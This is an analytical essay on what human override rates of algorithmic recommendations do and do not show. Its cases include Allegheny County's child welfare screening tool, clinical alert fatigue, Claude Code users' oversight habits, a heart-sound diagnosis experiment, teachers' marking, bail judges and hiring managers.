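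The 18% and 19% override rates include decisions that a county rule largely determined. About 15% of the children in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's later data belonged to families with an open case or investigation, and from July 2019 the county required staff to screen in nearly all new reports about such families. If 15% of the high-risk children came from these families and staff screened in all of them, the override rate for the remaining children was about 21%. Under the same assumption, the low-risk override rate would fall from 19% to about 5%, because most of the apparent overrides would be cases where staff followed the rule. Families with an open case probably have higher scores on average, so 15% is likely too low for the high-risk group and too high for the low-risk one.

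The override rate also depends on the denominator. In the later period, staff departed from the default for 1,267 children, which is 18% of the 6,854 children who had a default and 7% of the 18,873 who had a score category.

### How much the default changed decisions

Staff would have agreed with many of the defaults without seeing them. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated how many by calculating the scores the new model would have given children in 2015 and 2016, before the county had any tool, and comparing decisions for similar children in the two periods. The table shows the share of children that staff screened in, adjusted for differences such as age, earlier reports and the start of the pandemic.

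| Score category | Default in 2019–20 | Screened in before any tool | Screened in, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | Screen out | 33.0% | 25.5% |
| Low | None | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Medium | None | 44.6% | 40.8% |
| High | None | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| High-risk protocol | Screen in | 55.8% | 77.2% |

Without any algorithm, staff made the decision that the protocol now recommends for about 56 of every 100 children who met its high-risk criteria. With the protocol, they made it for 77 of every 100. So most of the agreement with the default would probably have occurred anyway.

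This also allows a rough estimate of reliance in Guo and colleagues' sense, which counts only cases where people would have decided differently on their own. Staff would previously have screened out 44 of every 100 children. They now screened in about 21 of those 44, so they followed the default in roughly half of these cases. The estimate assumes that nobody moved away from the default and that nothing else changed decisions about high-risk children. The second assumption is doubtful, given the new rules for families with an open case.

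The default seems to matter more than the information in the score. Screen-in rates barely changed for children in the high category, most of whom scored between 15 and 17 and had no default, but rose by 21 percentage points for those under the high-risk protocol. However, this difference may arise because staff pay more attention to extreme scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range but noticed very high and very low ones. Since the county attaches its defaults to scores near the ends of the scale, its data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

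Staff also seem to have chosen their remaining overrides better. Before the tool, 7.1% of high-risk children whom staff screened out were removed from home within 180 days, compared with 2.8% in the later period. Removals fell proportionally much less among high-risk children whom staff screened in, from 12.4% to 9.3%. An investigation can itself lead to a removal, so screened-out children will tend to look safer than they are, but that was true in both periods and doesn't obviously explain the larger drop.

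Case mix also affects real figures, such as the county's. Among children with a score category, the share that staff screened in rose by 6.3 points, from 45.4% before the tool to 51.8% in the later period. Over the same time, the high-risk group grew from 22% to 27% of these children. With the earlier mix of scores, the later screen-in rates would give 48.0%, so more than half of the increase came from the change in case mix. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's fuller adjustment, which covers all children, leaves an increase of only 1.8 points.

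### A glitch that showed staff the wrong scores

For more than two years, a fault in the county's software miscalculated some of the model's inputs. Database queries often returned zero for families that did have a history, so the scores that staff saw tended to be too low. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that screeners did not know about it. All the data behind the 61% concurrence rate come from the period of the fault.

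De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that staff saw with those that correct data would have produced. Staff screened in 66% of all cases with the mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged only because of the glitch. If the mistaken flags count as wrong recommendations, staff overrode 43% of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and fewer than 34% of the right ones (the false override rate), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Following the other 57% of mistaken flags may not have been an error in every case, since a caller can describe something serious about a family whose score should have been low.

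The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Of the cases staff screened in, investigators, who never see the score, opened a child welfare case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. These decisions are some of the best evidence that staff used their own judgement, but override rates don't include them because scores between 11 and 15 had no default.

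Staff did worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except in the highest score range, they screened in cases scored too high about as often as correctly scored ones.

Staff probably did not notice that particular scores were wrong. They had the caller's account and access to the correct records, so their own assessment would have tended to agree with the correct score whatever the screen showed. A survey from the tool's first months fits this explanation. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) reports that three screeners who did not use the score said they had already formed their recommendation before running it. Screeners also had to enter their own ratings of risk and safety, and one respondent complained that the software locked these once the score appeared.

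These ratings record what a screener thought before she saw the score. In the 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues, decisions followed the screeners' own ratings more closely than they followed the score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, among cases that should have had the mandatory flag, staff screened in about the same share whether or not the flag appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. That suggests the flag had little effect. Yet the share of such cases that staff screened in rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, with a sharp increase in the month the county introduced it. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the increase to the tool because they saw no change in policy at the time. But according to the county's 2019 summary, when the tool was introduced, screeners also began to make recommendations instead of only gathering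 information, and fewer households required a preliminary home visit. These changes may account for part of the increase.

### Senior and junior screeners

The staff in the glitch study had learned to screen calls without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would be as good at correcting the tool's errors. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with calls from December 2016 to December 2019. Senior screeners had handled at least 300 calls before the tool was introduced and at least 300 afterward, while junior screeners had started after its introduction and handled at least 300. Cheng and Chouldechova compared the two groups' decisions on calls with the same displayed score, adjusting for the type of allegation, the people involved, the month and the supervisor.

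Senior screeners were far more likely to screen in a call than junior screeners, whose decisions followed the scores more closely. This could mean that juniors deferred more. If so, they should also have followed the wrong scores more often, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for the glitch. Perhaps juniors had learned to weigh family history much as the model does, or perhaps there were too few miscalculated scores to reveal a difference.

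An override rate could easily make senior screeners look more compliant than juniors even when their decisions follow the scores less closely. Suppose seniors want to investigate 80% of high-scoring calls and 40% of low-scoring ones, while juniors want to investigate 70% and 20%. If the only default is to screen in high-scoring calls, as it was in Allegheny until November 2018, seniors disagree with 20% of defaults and juniors with 30%. Once the county adds a default to screen out low-scoring calls, seniors disagree with 40% of those defaults and juniors with 20%. Supervisors have the final say, so the recorded override rate would also depend on how often they back each group.

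### Overriding a score that is accurate

An accurate risk score can still be a poor reason to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. The Colorado model relies mostly on a family's past involvement with child protection and does not use the new allegation. A child with a long history will probably get a high score, but staff should not investigate if the caller's report does not meet the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. A child with no history may get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse.

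Suppose that 15 of every 100 calls with a high-risk default do not meet the legal standard. A supervisor who applies the law should override at least 15% of the defaults, even if the scores predict perfectly. An auditor who checked her overrides only against later outcomes could count some as mistakes, because a few of those children may later come to harm for reasons nobody mentioned in the call.

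De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore warn against treating adherence as a measure of trust. Workers may believe that a score predicts removal well and still set it aside because of what the caller said, because someone investigated the family last month, or because the county has too few investigators. Capacity seems to matter in Allegheny, where staff screened in around 45% of calls overall both before and after the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the county investigating as many cases as its resources allow. With a fixed number of investigations, staff who accept one more high-risk default must turn down another call.

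Some disagreement is about what the score means. A county analyst told Hornby Zeller Associates that staff needed frequent reminders that the score does not describe the current allegation. Another said that the tool predicts future reports or removal from home, while staff usually use "risk" to mean imminent danger of serious harm. In the survey, 72% of the 18 screeners who responded said that the score occasionally seemed inaccurate. Some of those scores may have been accurate predictions that seemed wrong to screeners who were judging immediate danger.

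Good reasons of this kind are also convenient excuses. Wildeman found that when caseworkers disagreed with the score, they cited its emphasis on history and lack of context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. These objections apply to almost every score, so a worker can raise them even when nothing in the call should outweigh the family's record. An auditor would need to check whether something in the call did. In Allegheny, where the county records the type of allegation, she could start by checking whether supervisors override the high-risk default more often when the allegation is minor.

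### Fairness and the racial gap

A supervisor may also override a default because she thinks the score is unfair to a family. The model has more data on families who have used public services, so it may penalise them for having sought help. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff corrected for this by neighbourhood. Among cases that should have had the mandatory flag, the share staff screened in did not vary with the local poverty rate.

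Racial differences in screen-in rates depend heavily on which factors are held constant. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a 2023 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool cut the gap in screen-in rates between Black and White children in the highest-risk calls from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report a similar change. Under the high-risk protocol, staff screened in 77.6% of Black children and 78.3% of White children after adjustment, compared with 58.7% and 51.6% of similar children before the tool. If people apply a default less evenly when they have more discretion, fewer overrides could mean more equal treatment of children with the same score.

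Across all children, the unadjusted gap in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's data roughly doubled, from 6.7 to 13.5 points. The adjusted gap narrowed slightly, from 5.0 to 3.4 points, a change that could be chance. These results may differ partly because the adjustment compares children in the same score category, which removes any gap that arises because one group gets high scores more often.

Suppose that 40% of Black children and 20% of White children get a high-risk default, and that staff used to screen in half of every group. If the default raises the rate to 80% for the children it covers, the overall rate rises to 62% for Black children and 56% for White children. This is a six-point gap overall, even though Black and White children with the same score are screened in at the same rate. Supervisors could close the overall gap by overriding 35% of the high-risk defaults for Black children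 and 20% of those for White children, but they would then treat children with the same score differently.

Whether those extra overrides would be fair depends partly on whether the higher scores reflect a higher risk of harm or a longer record of contact with the authorities. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince note that nobody knows the true rate of neglect and maltreatment in either group. The Colorado trial measured hospital admissions for children's injuries, which depend less on caseworkers' decisions. The county's summary reports that the tool halved the racial gap in screen-in rates and reduced the gap in injury admissions by 56%. A gap can narrow because one group does better or the other does worse, so these figures alone don't show whether fewer children were hurt.

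## What a rising or falling override rate shows

An organisation that compares its override rate with its own past rate avoids some of the problems of comparing reviewers who have different caseloads, but a change in the rate can also have many causes. If an office's rate falls from 11.6% to 7.0% in a year, its staff may have become complacent, or a new version of the software may be making fewer mistakes.

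Suppose last year the tool was wrong in 10% of cases (e), and reviewers overrode 80% of the wrong recommendations (h) and 4% of the right ones (f). The table shows three changes that would each lower the override rate to 7.0%.

| | e | h | f | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10% | 80% | 4% | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| Better algorithm | 4% | 80% | 4% | 7.0% | 4.6% |
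| Less attentive reviewers | 10% | 34% | 4% | 7.0% | 10.2% |
| More cautious reviewers | 10% | 70% | 0% | 7.0% | 3.0% |

If reviewers' attention has slipped this far, the office makes slightly more mistakes than it would without review. The cautious reviewers catch fewer errors than they did last year but no longer override correct recommendations, so their decisions are the most accurate in the table.

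A steady override rate can be misleading too. If the tool's error rate rises to 15% while reviewers' catch rate falls to about 55%, the override rate stays at about 11.6%, but the share of wrong final decisions rises from 5.6% to about 10%.

### What can move the rate

| What changes | Effect on e, h and f | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| A better version of the algorithm | e falls | Usually falls |
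| Harder cases | e rises, h may fall | Usually rises |
| A lower alert threshold, which adds false alarms | e rises | Usually rises |
| Reviewers get used to accepting recommendations | h and f fall | Falls |
| Reviewers get used to dismissing alerts | h and f rise | Rises |
| Reviewers learn where the algorithm goes wrong | h rises, f falls | Rises or falls |
| Overrides need a supervisor's approval | h and f fall | Falls |
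| The log starts counting partial changes as overrides | Only the recorded h and f rise | Rises |

Habituation means responding less to something because it has become familiar. It lowers the override rate when accepting is easier, as when a bank's software recommends approving a loan, and raises the rate when overriding is easier, as when hospital staff can simply close a warning. A rising rate could therefore be a bad sign in a hospital but a good one in a bank.

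A change in the override rate between two periods has three parts, which add up exactly:

Change in O = (change in e)·(average h − average f) + (average e)·(change in h) + (1 − average e)·(change in f)

Each average is the mean of the values in the two periods. Suppose e falls from 10% to 6% because the algorithm improves, h falls from 80% to 50% because reviewers pay less attention, and f stays at 4%. The override rate falls from 11.6% to 6.8%, and the better algorithm and the reduced attention each account for about 2.4 of the 4.8 percentage points.

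The formula also shows that when the algorithm is rarely wrong, the trend in the override rate depends mostly on how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, so it can be a poor guide to whether they still catch errors. For example, if the algorithm is wrong in 1% of cases, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 40% lowers the override rate by 0.4 points, while a fall in false overrides from 4% to 3% lowers it by about one point.

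If the mix of cases has changed, the auditor should first separate out that effect. For each case type, she multiplies the change in its share of the caseload by its average override rate, then adds the results to get the part of the trend due to case mix. The rest comes from changes within case types, and she can apply the three-part formula to each type.

### Separating the causes

The override log doesn't contain e, h or f, so the office has to collect other evidence. The most useful step is to compare only cases of the same type that went through the same version of the algorithm. If the rate still fell, neither a new version nor a change in the mix of those types can explain the fall.

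The office should also keep a dated list of new versions, thresholds, default settings, override rules and logging changes. A new form or threshold usually causes a jump in the override rate on the day it arrives, while habituation and learning tend to change the rate gradually. If the office installs a new version and changes its log on the same day, the list won't show which one caused a jump. It would do better to make one change at a time, or to give the new version to a random half of its reviewers and compare the two halves.

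The list won't include undetected faults. Allegheny County's screening tool miscalculated scores for more than two years without the screeners knowing. An auditor could look for such faults by rechecking a random sample of recommendations each quarter, which estimates e directly. She could also find out what a new version changes by running it on last year's cases and examining those where it disagrees with the old version.

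Planted errors are the most direct way to measure h. An auditor would need about 620 ordinary cases from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the override rate from 11.6% to 7.0%, and she still wouldn't know the cause. She would need only about 20 planted errors a year to have the same chance of detecting the underlying fall in the catch rate, from 80% to 34%.

Finally, she should compare the same people over time. If experienced staff leave and new staff override less, the office's rate falls even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

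### Do doctors tire of alerts?

Alert fatigue is the best-known explanation for a rising override rate. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two versions of it. The first, desensitisation, is that doctors respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The second, cognitive overload, is that doctors get so many alerts, especially uninformative ones, that they can't pick out the important ones. The researchers used 1.6 million drug alerts and care reminders that 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at New York health centres received between 2010 and mid-2013.

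The evidence favoured overload. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were about 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance was also about 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

If clinicians had become desensitised, their responses to new reminders should have declined over time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that responses peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. They think that patients who came later in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere. If so, the reminder became less relevant and clinicians were right to override it more often. A manager who saw only the override rate could easily have attributed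 the rise to fatigue.

Six reminders and 46 clinicians are too few to rule out desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of alerts asking doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, which looks more like desensitisation, although doctors may also have referred their most suitable patients early on.

The overload result has a similar weakness. Nobody judged whether the 1.6 million alerts were relevant, and a repeated warning about a drug the patient already tolerates probably isn't. Clinicians may therefore override more repeated alerts because they are tired, or because they correctly see that the alerts are irrelevant.

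Repeated reminders can raise the override rate even if clinicians' behavior doesn't change. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode later repeats for the same patient 87.9% of the time. If clinicians override 800 of 1,000 new reminders and the software shows those 800 again, they would override about 703 of the repeats at that rate, and the overall rate would rise from 80% to 83.5%.

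Removing alerts can lower the override rate. Ancker and colleagues cite as evidence of overload a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant alerts. But retiring half of all alerts would cause that fall even if the pharmacists accepted exactly the same alerts as before. To show that the pharmacists paid more attention, someone would have to compare their responses to the remaining alerts before and after the change.

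### Ten years of opioid allergy alerts

The longest series comes from two large Boston hospitals, where Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) studied warnings that a patient might be allergic to an opioid painkiller a doctor had ordered (*High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*). Between 2004 and 2013, the override rate rose from 85.1% to 89.7%, and the number of alerts a year rose from 10,500 to 55,048. As far as the researchers knew, nobody made major changes to the ordering system during that time.

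Topaz and colleagues suggest that alert fatigue may be part of the reason. But doctors also acted on more alerts, cancelling about 5,700 orders in 2013, up from about 1,600 in 2004. The researchers point to rising opioid prescriptions in the United States, which would bring more alerts and possibly different patients.

A change in the mix of alerts might explain even more. Some alerts appeared because the drug exactly matched an allergy in the patient's record, and others because it belonged to a related group, such as oxycodone for a patient allergic to codeine. Over the ten years, doctors overrode 74% of the exact matches and 91% of the looser ones. If both rates stayed constant, the share of looser matches would have to grow from 65% to 93% to produce the whole rise from 85.1% to 89.7%. That is a large increase, and Topaz and colleagues don't give the yearly shares, but a smaller one could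 explain some of the trend.

Outdated entries in patients' records could be another cause. Hospital doctors told the researchers that they were reluctant to change a patient's allergy list because they considered this the primary care doctor's job. An outdated entry would then trigger an alert every time someone ordered the drug, and doctors would be right to override it. As these entries accumulate, the override rate could rise without any change in the software or the doctors.

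Topaz and colleagues also place their result in a longer trend in override rates, from about 50% in 1995 to 80% in 2002 and 90% in 2013. The first two figures cover all drug allergy alerts, but the last covers only those for opioids. Across all drugs, the rate for 2004 to 2013 was 83.9%, so most of the apparent rise since 2002 comes from narrowing the figure to opioids. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports a rate of 98.9% for 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, which can extend this series only if the hospitals and alert rules are comparable.

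### Experienced users of coding agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code users found that experienced users let the program act without asking permission more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeds 40% by the time users have had 750 sessions. Over the same range, the share of turns (stretches of the program's work) that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%.

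Experienced users would look careless to an analyst who counted only approvals, but more vigilant than beginners to one who counted only interruptions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Anthropic interprets this pattern as users moving from reviewing each action to intervening only when needed as they gain experience. Because they no longer reject actions at the permission prompt, some of their objections probably show up as interruptions instead.

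The rise in interruptions may also have other causes. In the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A longer turn gives the user more to object to, so interruptions per turn can rise even if interruptions per hour do not. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from those who stop after ten.

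Changes in approval rates are equally hard to interpret. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code requires users to approve each action by default. Some new users may want to give it more autonomy from the start but take time to find the setting. Among Anthropic staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better program needs fewer corrections, so the fall is at least partly good news, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors people caught.

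Anthropic's later experiment with planted dangerous commands measured that more directly. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is large and fits habituation, though testers with long sessions may have differed from the others. Because dangerous commands are rare, the drop would hardly have changed the ordinary rejection rate.

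Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have by default used an automated check instead of most permission prompts. The remaining prompts will probably involve a different mix of users and actions, so anyone who plots the rejection rate across that date will be comparing different sets of recommendations.

### Doctors and a failing AI

A rising override rate can be a sign that the software has stopped working, if reviewers notice enough of the errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI.

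The researchers told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as another sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened, while the other half gave their own answer first and could then revise it.

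Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58.3% is also that block's override rate. The paper gives no override rate for the first block, but the limits on the final error rate imply a range for it.

| | First ten cases | Last ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10% | 100% |
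| Correct final answers | 81.5% | 58.3% |
| Override rate | between 9% and 29% | 58.3% |
| Overrides that were right | at most 35% | 100% |

When the share of wrong recommendations rose by 90 points, the override rate rose by only 30 to 50 points. Participants still accepted about four in ten recommendations from an AI that was always wrong.

Reviewers rejected between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct recommendations in the first block, which made them less accurate than the AI alone. In the middle two blocks, they were more accurate than the AI. The precision of overrides can therefore improve because the AI gets worse, even if reviewers get no better at judging heart sounds.

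Giving an answer before seeing the AI's did not help. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite, though individual results varied so widely that the gap could be chance. Participants' initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Colorado's proposal to treat a judgement recorded beforehand as evidence of independence would therefore have counted reviewers as independent even if they then gave up correct answers.

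Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Yet a hospital that tracked the override rate across the whole group would have seen it at least double within 40 cases per person. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions.

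Smaller failures would be harder to see. If reviewers catch 58% of errors and wrongly override 15% of right recommendations, doubling the AI's error rate from 10% to 20% would raise the override rate by only about four points. A slight change in the patients could raise it just as much. The experiment left out much that doctors normally have, such as a patient in the room and other test results. The AI also always deteriorated in the same order.

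### The same score with a different label

Reviewers may also behave differently because they believe a recommendation comes from a different source. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers then gave the exercise the mark they thought it deserved. The researchers told a random half that the suggestion came from a colleague, and the others that it came from an algorithm.

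The suggested mark was always wrong by three points. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers out of five, which deserved 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh. Others saw an exercise with only one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the suggested mark was too lenient. A list next to the exercise showed which answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had made the suggestion, and 1.58 points if they thought an algorithm had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average error was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily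 be chance.

The label therefore weakened corrections in only one direction. Whatever the label, teachers also left a larger error when the mark was too lenient than when it was too harsh. So an organisation's override rate could change if a new version of its software made the same number of mistakes but more of them were lenient.

It's less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' view that the algorithm was competent. But they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms for both kinds of error, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers answered the questions about competence after marking, so some may have been justifying the marks they had already given. The effect seemed stronger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

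The experiment measured how far each mark was from the fair one, not how many teachers changed the suggestion. The AI label may have led more teachers to leave the suggested 5 alone, which would lower the override rate. Or the same number may have raised it, but by less, which would leave the rate unchanged. A school that replaced its first markers with software and counted only changed marks might not notice that teachers' corrections had become smaller.

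## Judging overrides by their outcomes: bail, hiring and appeals

In the experiments with heart sounds and school exercises, the researchers knew the right answer to every case, so they could tell which overrides were justified. Courts and employers rarely know the right answer. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice has to wait to see whether the defendant returns to court, and a company that hires a low-scoring applicant has to see how she does in the job. These outcomes are often the only evidence of precision, the share of overrides that were right.

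Many decisions can't be judged by their outcomes, because the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, and a rejected applicant has no performance record in the job. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

### How missing outcomes mislead

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 defendants, and the court knows from earlier years that about 100 of them would miss a court date if all were released. A judge overrides 200 of the recommendations at random and keeps those defendants in jail. About 20 of the 200 would have missed court, and about 180 would have turned up.

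The judge's overrides prevented 20 missed court dates, reducing the total from the usual 100 to 80. But she detained 200 people to do this, and 180 of them would have come to court, so her precision was 10%. The court's records show the drop in missed dates, and none by the people she detained, but not the unnecessary detentions, because nobody can observe what those people would have done if released.

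Missing outcomes can also make a good judge look ordinary. Suppose another judge also detains 200 of the 1,000, but she is good at spotting risky defendants, and 60 of her 200 would have missed court. Only 40 of the 800 people she releases miss a date, or 5%. An analyst who used her records to test the algorithm would find that 5% of the people it recommended releasing missed court. The true figure is 10%, but her records don't show it because she detained many of the risky people the algorithm would have released.

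### Bail judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided this problem for bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Their data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detaining those who scored 6. Judges saw the score in a report that also contained information the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. The judges usually decided before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes.

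The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. This makes bail unusually easy to study, because a judge who ignored the algorithm could not lawfully have been pursuing another goal.

| Recommendation | Cases | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 12% |
| Detain | 5,863 | 54% |
| All | 37,855 | 18% |

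The 54% figure is a little misleading because Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as released if he got out before trial for any reason, including by paying bail. Judges had set money bail for 82% of the people released despite a recommendation to detain. Some of those judges may have set an amount they expected the defendant to be unable to pay. If he paid anyway, his release counts as an override, but it isn't evidence that the judge disagreed with the algorithm.

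Of the people released against a recommendation to detain, 29% committed misconduct, compared with 14% of those whom both the judge and the algorithm wanted to release. Nobody knows how the 2,721 people who stayed in jail would have behaved, so we can't tell from these figures whether the judges released the safer half, or whether the 71% of overrides without misconduct were good decisions.

A judge may also override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than it does, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues wanted to test only judgement of risk, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 of every 100 defendants, they compared her 85 with the 85 who had the lowest risk scores. If more of her 85 commit misconduct than the algorithm's 85, her overrides have made decisions less accurate.

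Some of the algorithm's 85 were in jail, so their outcomes are missing. The method fills the gap in five steps:

1. The court staffs its bail hearings in rotating shifts. Among defendants arrested at about the same time, which judge gets which case is close to random, so judges see similar defendants.
2. The researchers take all defendants up to a certain risk score. For each judge, they calculate the share she released and the share of those who committed misconduct.
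3. They draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. If judges who release 80% of this group see 10% misconduct, and those who release 90% see 12%, the line gives 14% for the whole group.
4. They repeat this for other risk scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
5. They compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, and correct for chance, since some judges had few cases.

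The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judges. This extrapolation is fairly short here because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Angelova and colleagues calculate that without random assignment, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether none or all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved if released.

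### Most judges did worse, and a few did better

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the journal version.

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. Misconduct among the people judges released was 15.9%, while the estimate for all defendants is 14.7%, so the judges seem to have released people who were slightly riskier than average. (Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because 15.9% of the 83% who got out is only 13.2% of all defendants.)

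I would trust the comparison with the algorithm more than the comparison with chance.

When Angelova and colleagues change how they draw the line or adjust for shifts, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm stays between 87% and 98%, while the share who do worse than random release ranges from 41% to 92%. If misconduct includes only missed court dates, 76% of judges do worse than the algorithm but only 20% do worse than random release.

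The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to say for certain who belongs to the 10%. But good performance seems to reflect skill and not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

How often judges overrode the algorithm did not reliably predict how good they were. Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. A judge was 1.4 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group for each additional point in her override rate, but the plausible range runs from 4.7 points less likely to 1.8 points more likely. Angelova and colleagues say this rules out the idea that the best judges simply follow the algorithm more. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 62 judges, because the range leaves room for a substantial link. Still, override rates would have given a chief judge little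 help in identifying the best judges.

The two groups also overrode the algorithm for similar defendants, judging by the facts the algorithm used, such as prior arrests. They differed in what they did with other information:

- Weaker judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address than a similar defendant without one, although the address said little about risk. For stronger judges the gap was 3 points.
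- Weaker judges set money bail more often. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision, or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.
- After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges released about 6 points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them in the next four shifts. Stronger judges didn't change.

Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger ones put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, and less on race.

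The stronger group in these comparisons includes every judge with less than a 90% chance of doing worse than the algorithm. It therefore doesn't match the best 10% exactly, and some of its members probably do worse than the algorithm too. The group handled 21% of the cases.

### Hiring managers and exceptions

Hiring managers aren't assigned applicants more or less at random, as bail judges are assigned cases, so Hoffman, Kahn and Li needed a different approach in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015). They studied 15 companies that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or call centre jobs. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

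Hoffman and colleagues count an exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired a yellow over a green, or a red over a yellow or green. One yellow hire with three unhired greens makes three exceptions. They divide the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and the same number of hires.

Suppose a manager has five green, three yellow and two red applicants for four jobs, and hires three greens and one yellow. She passed over two greens for the yellow, so she made two exceptions. The most she could have made is 22, by hiring both reds and two yellows, so her exception rate is 2/22, or 9%. If she had had only three green applicants, hiring them and one yellow would have involved no exceptions. A count of yellow hires would be the same in both cases.

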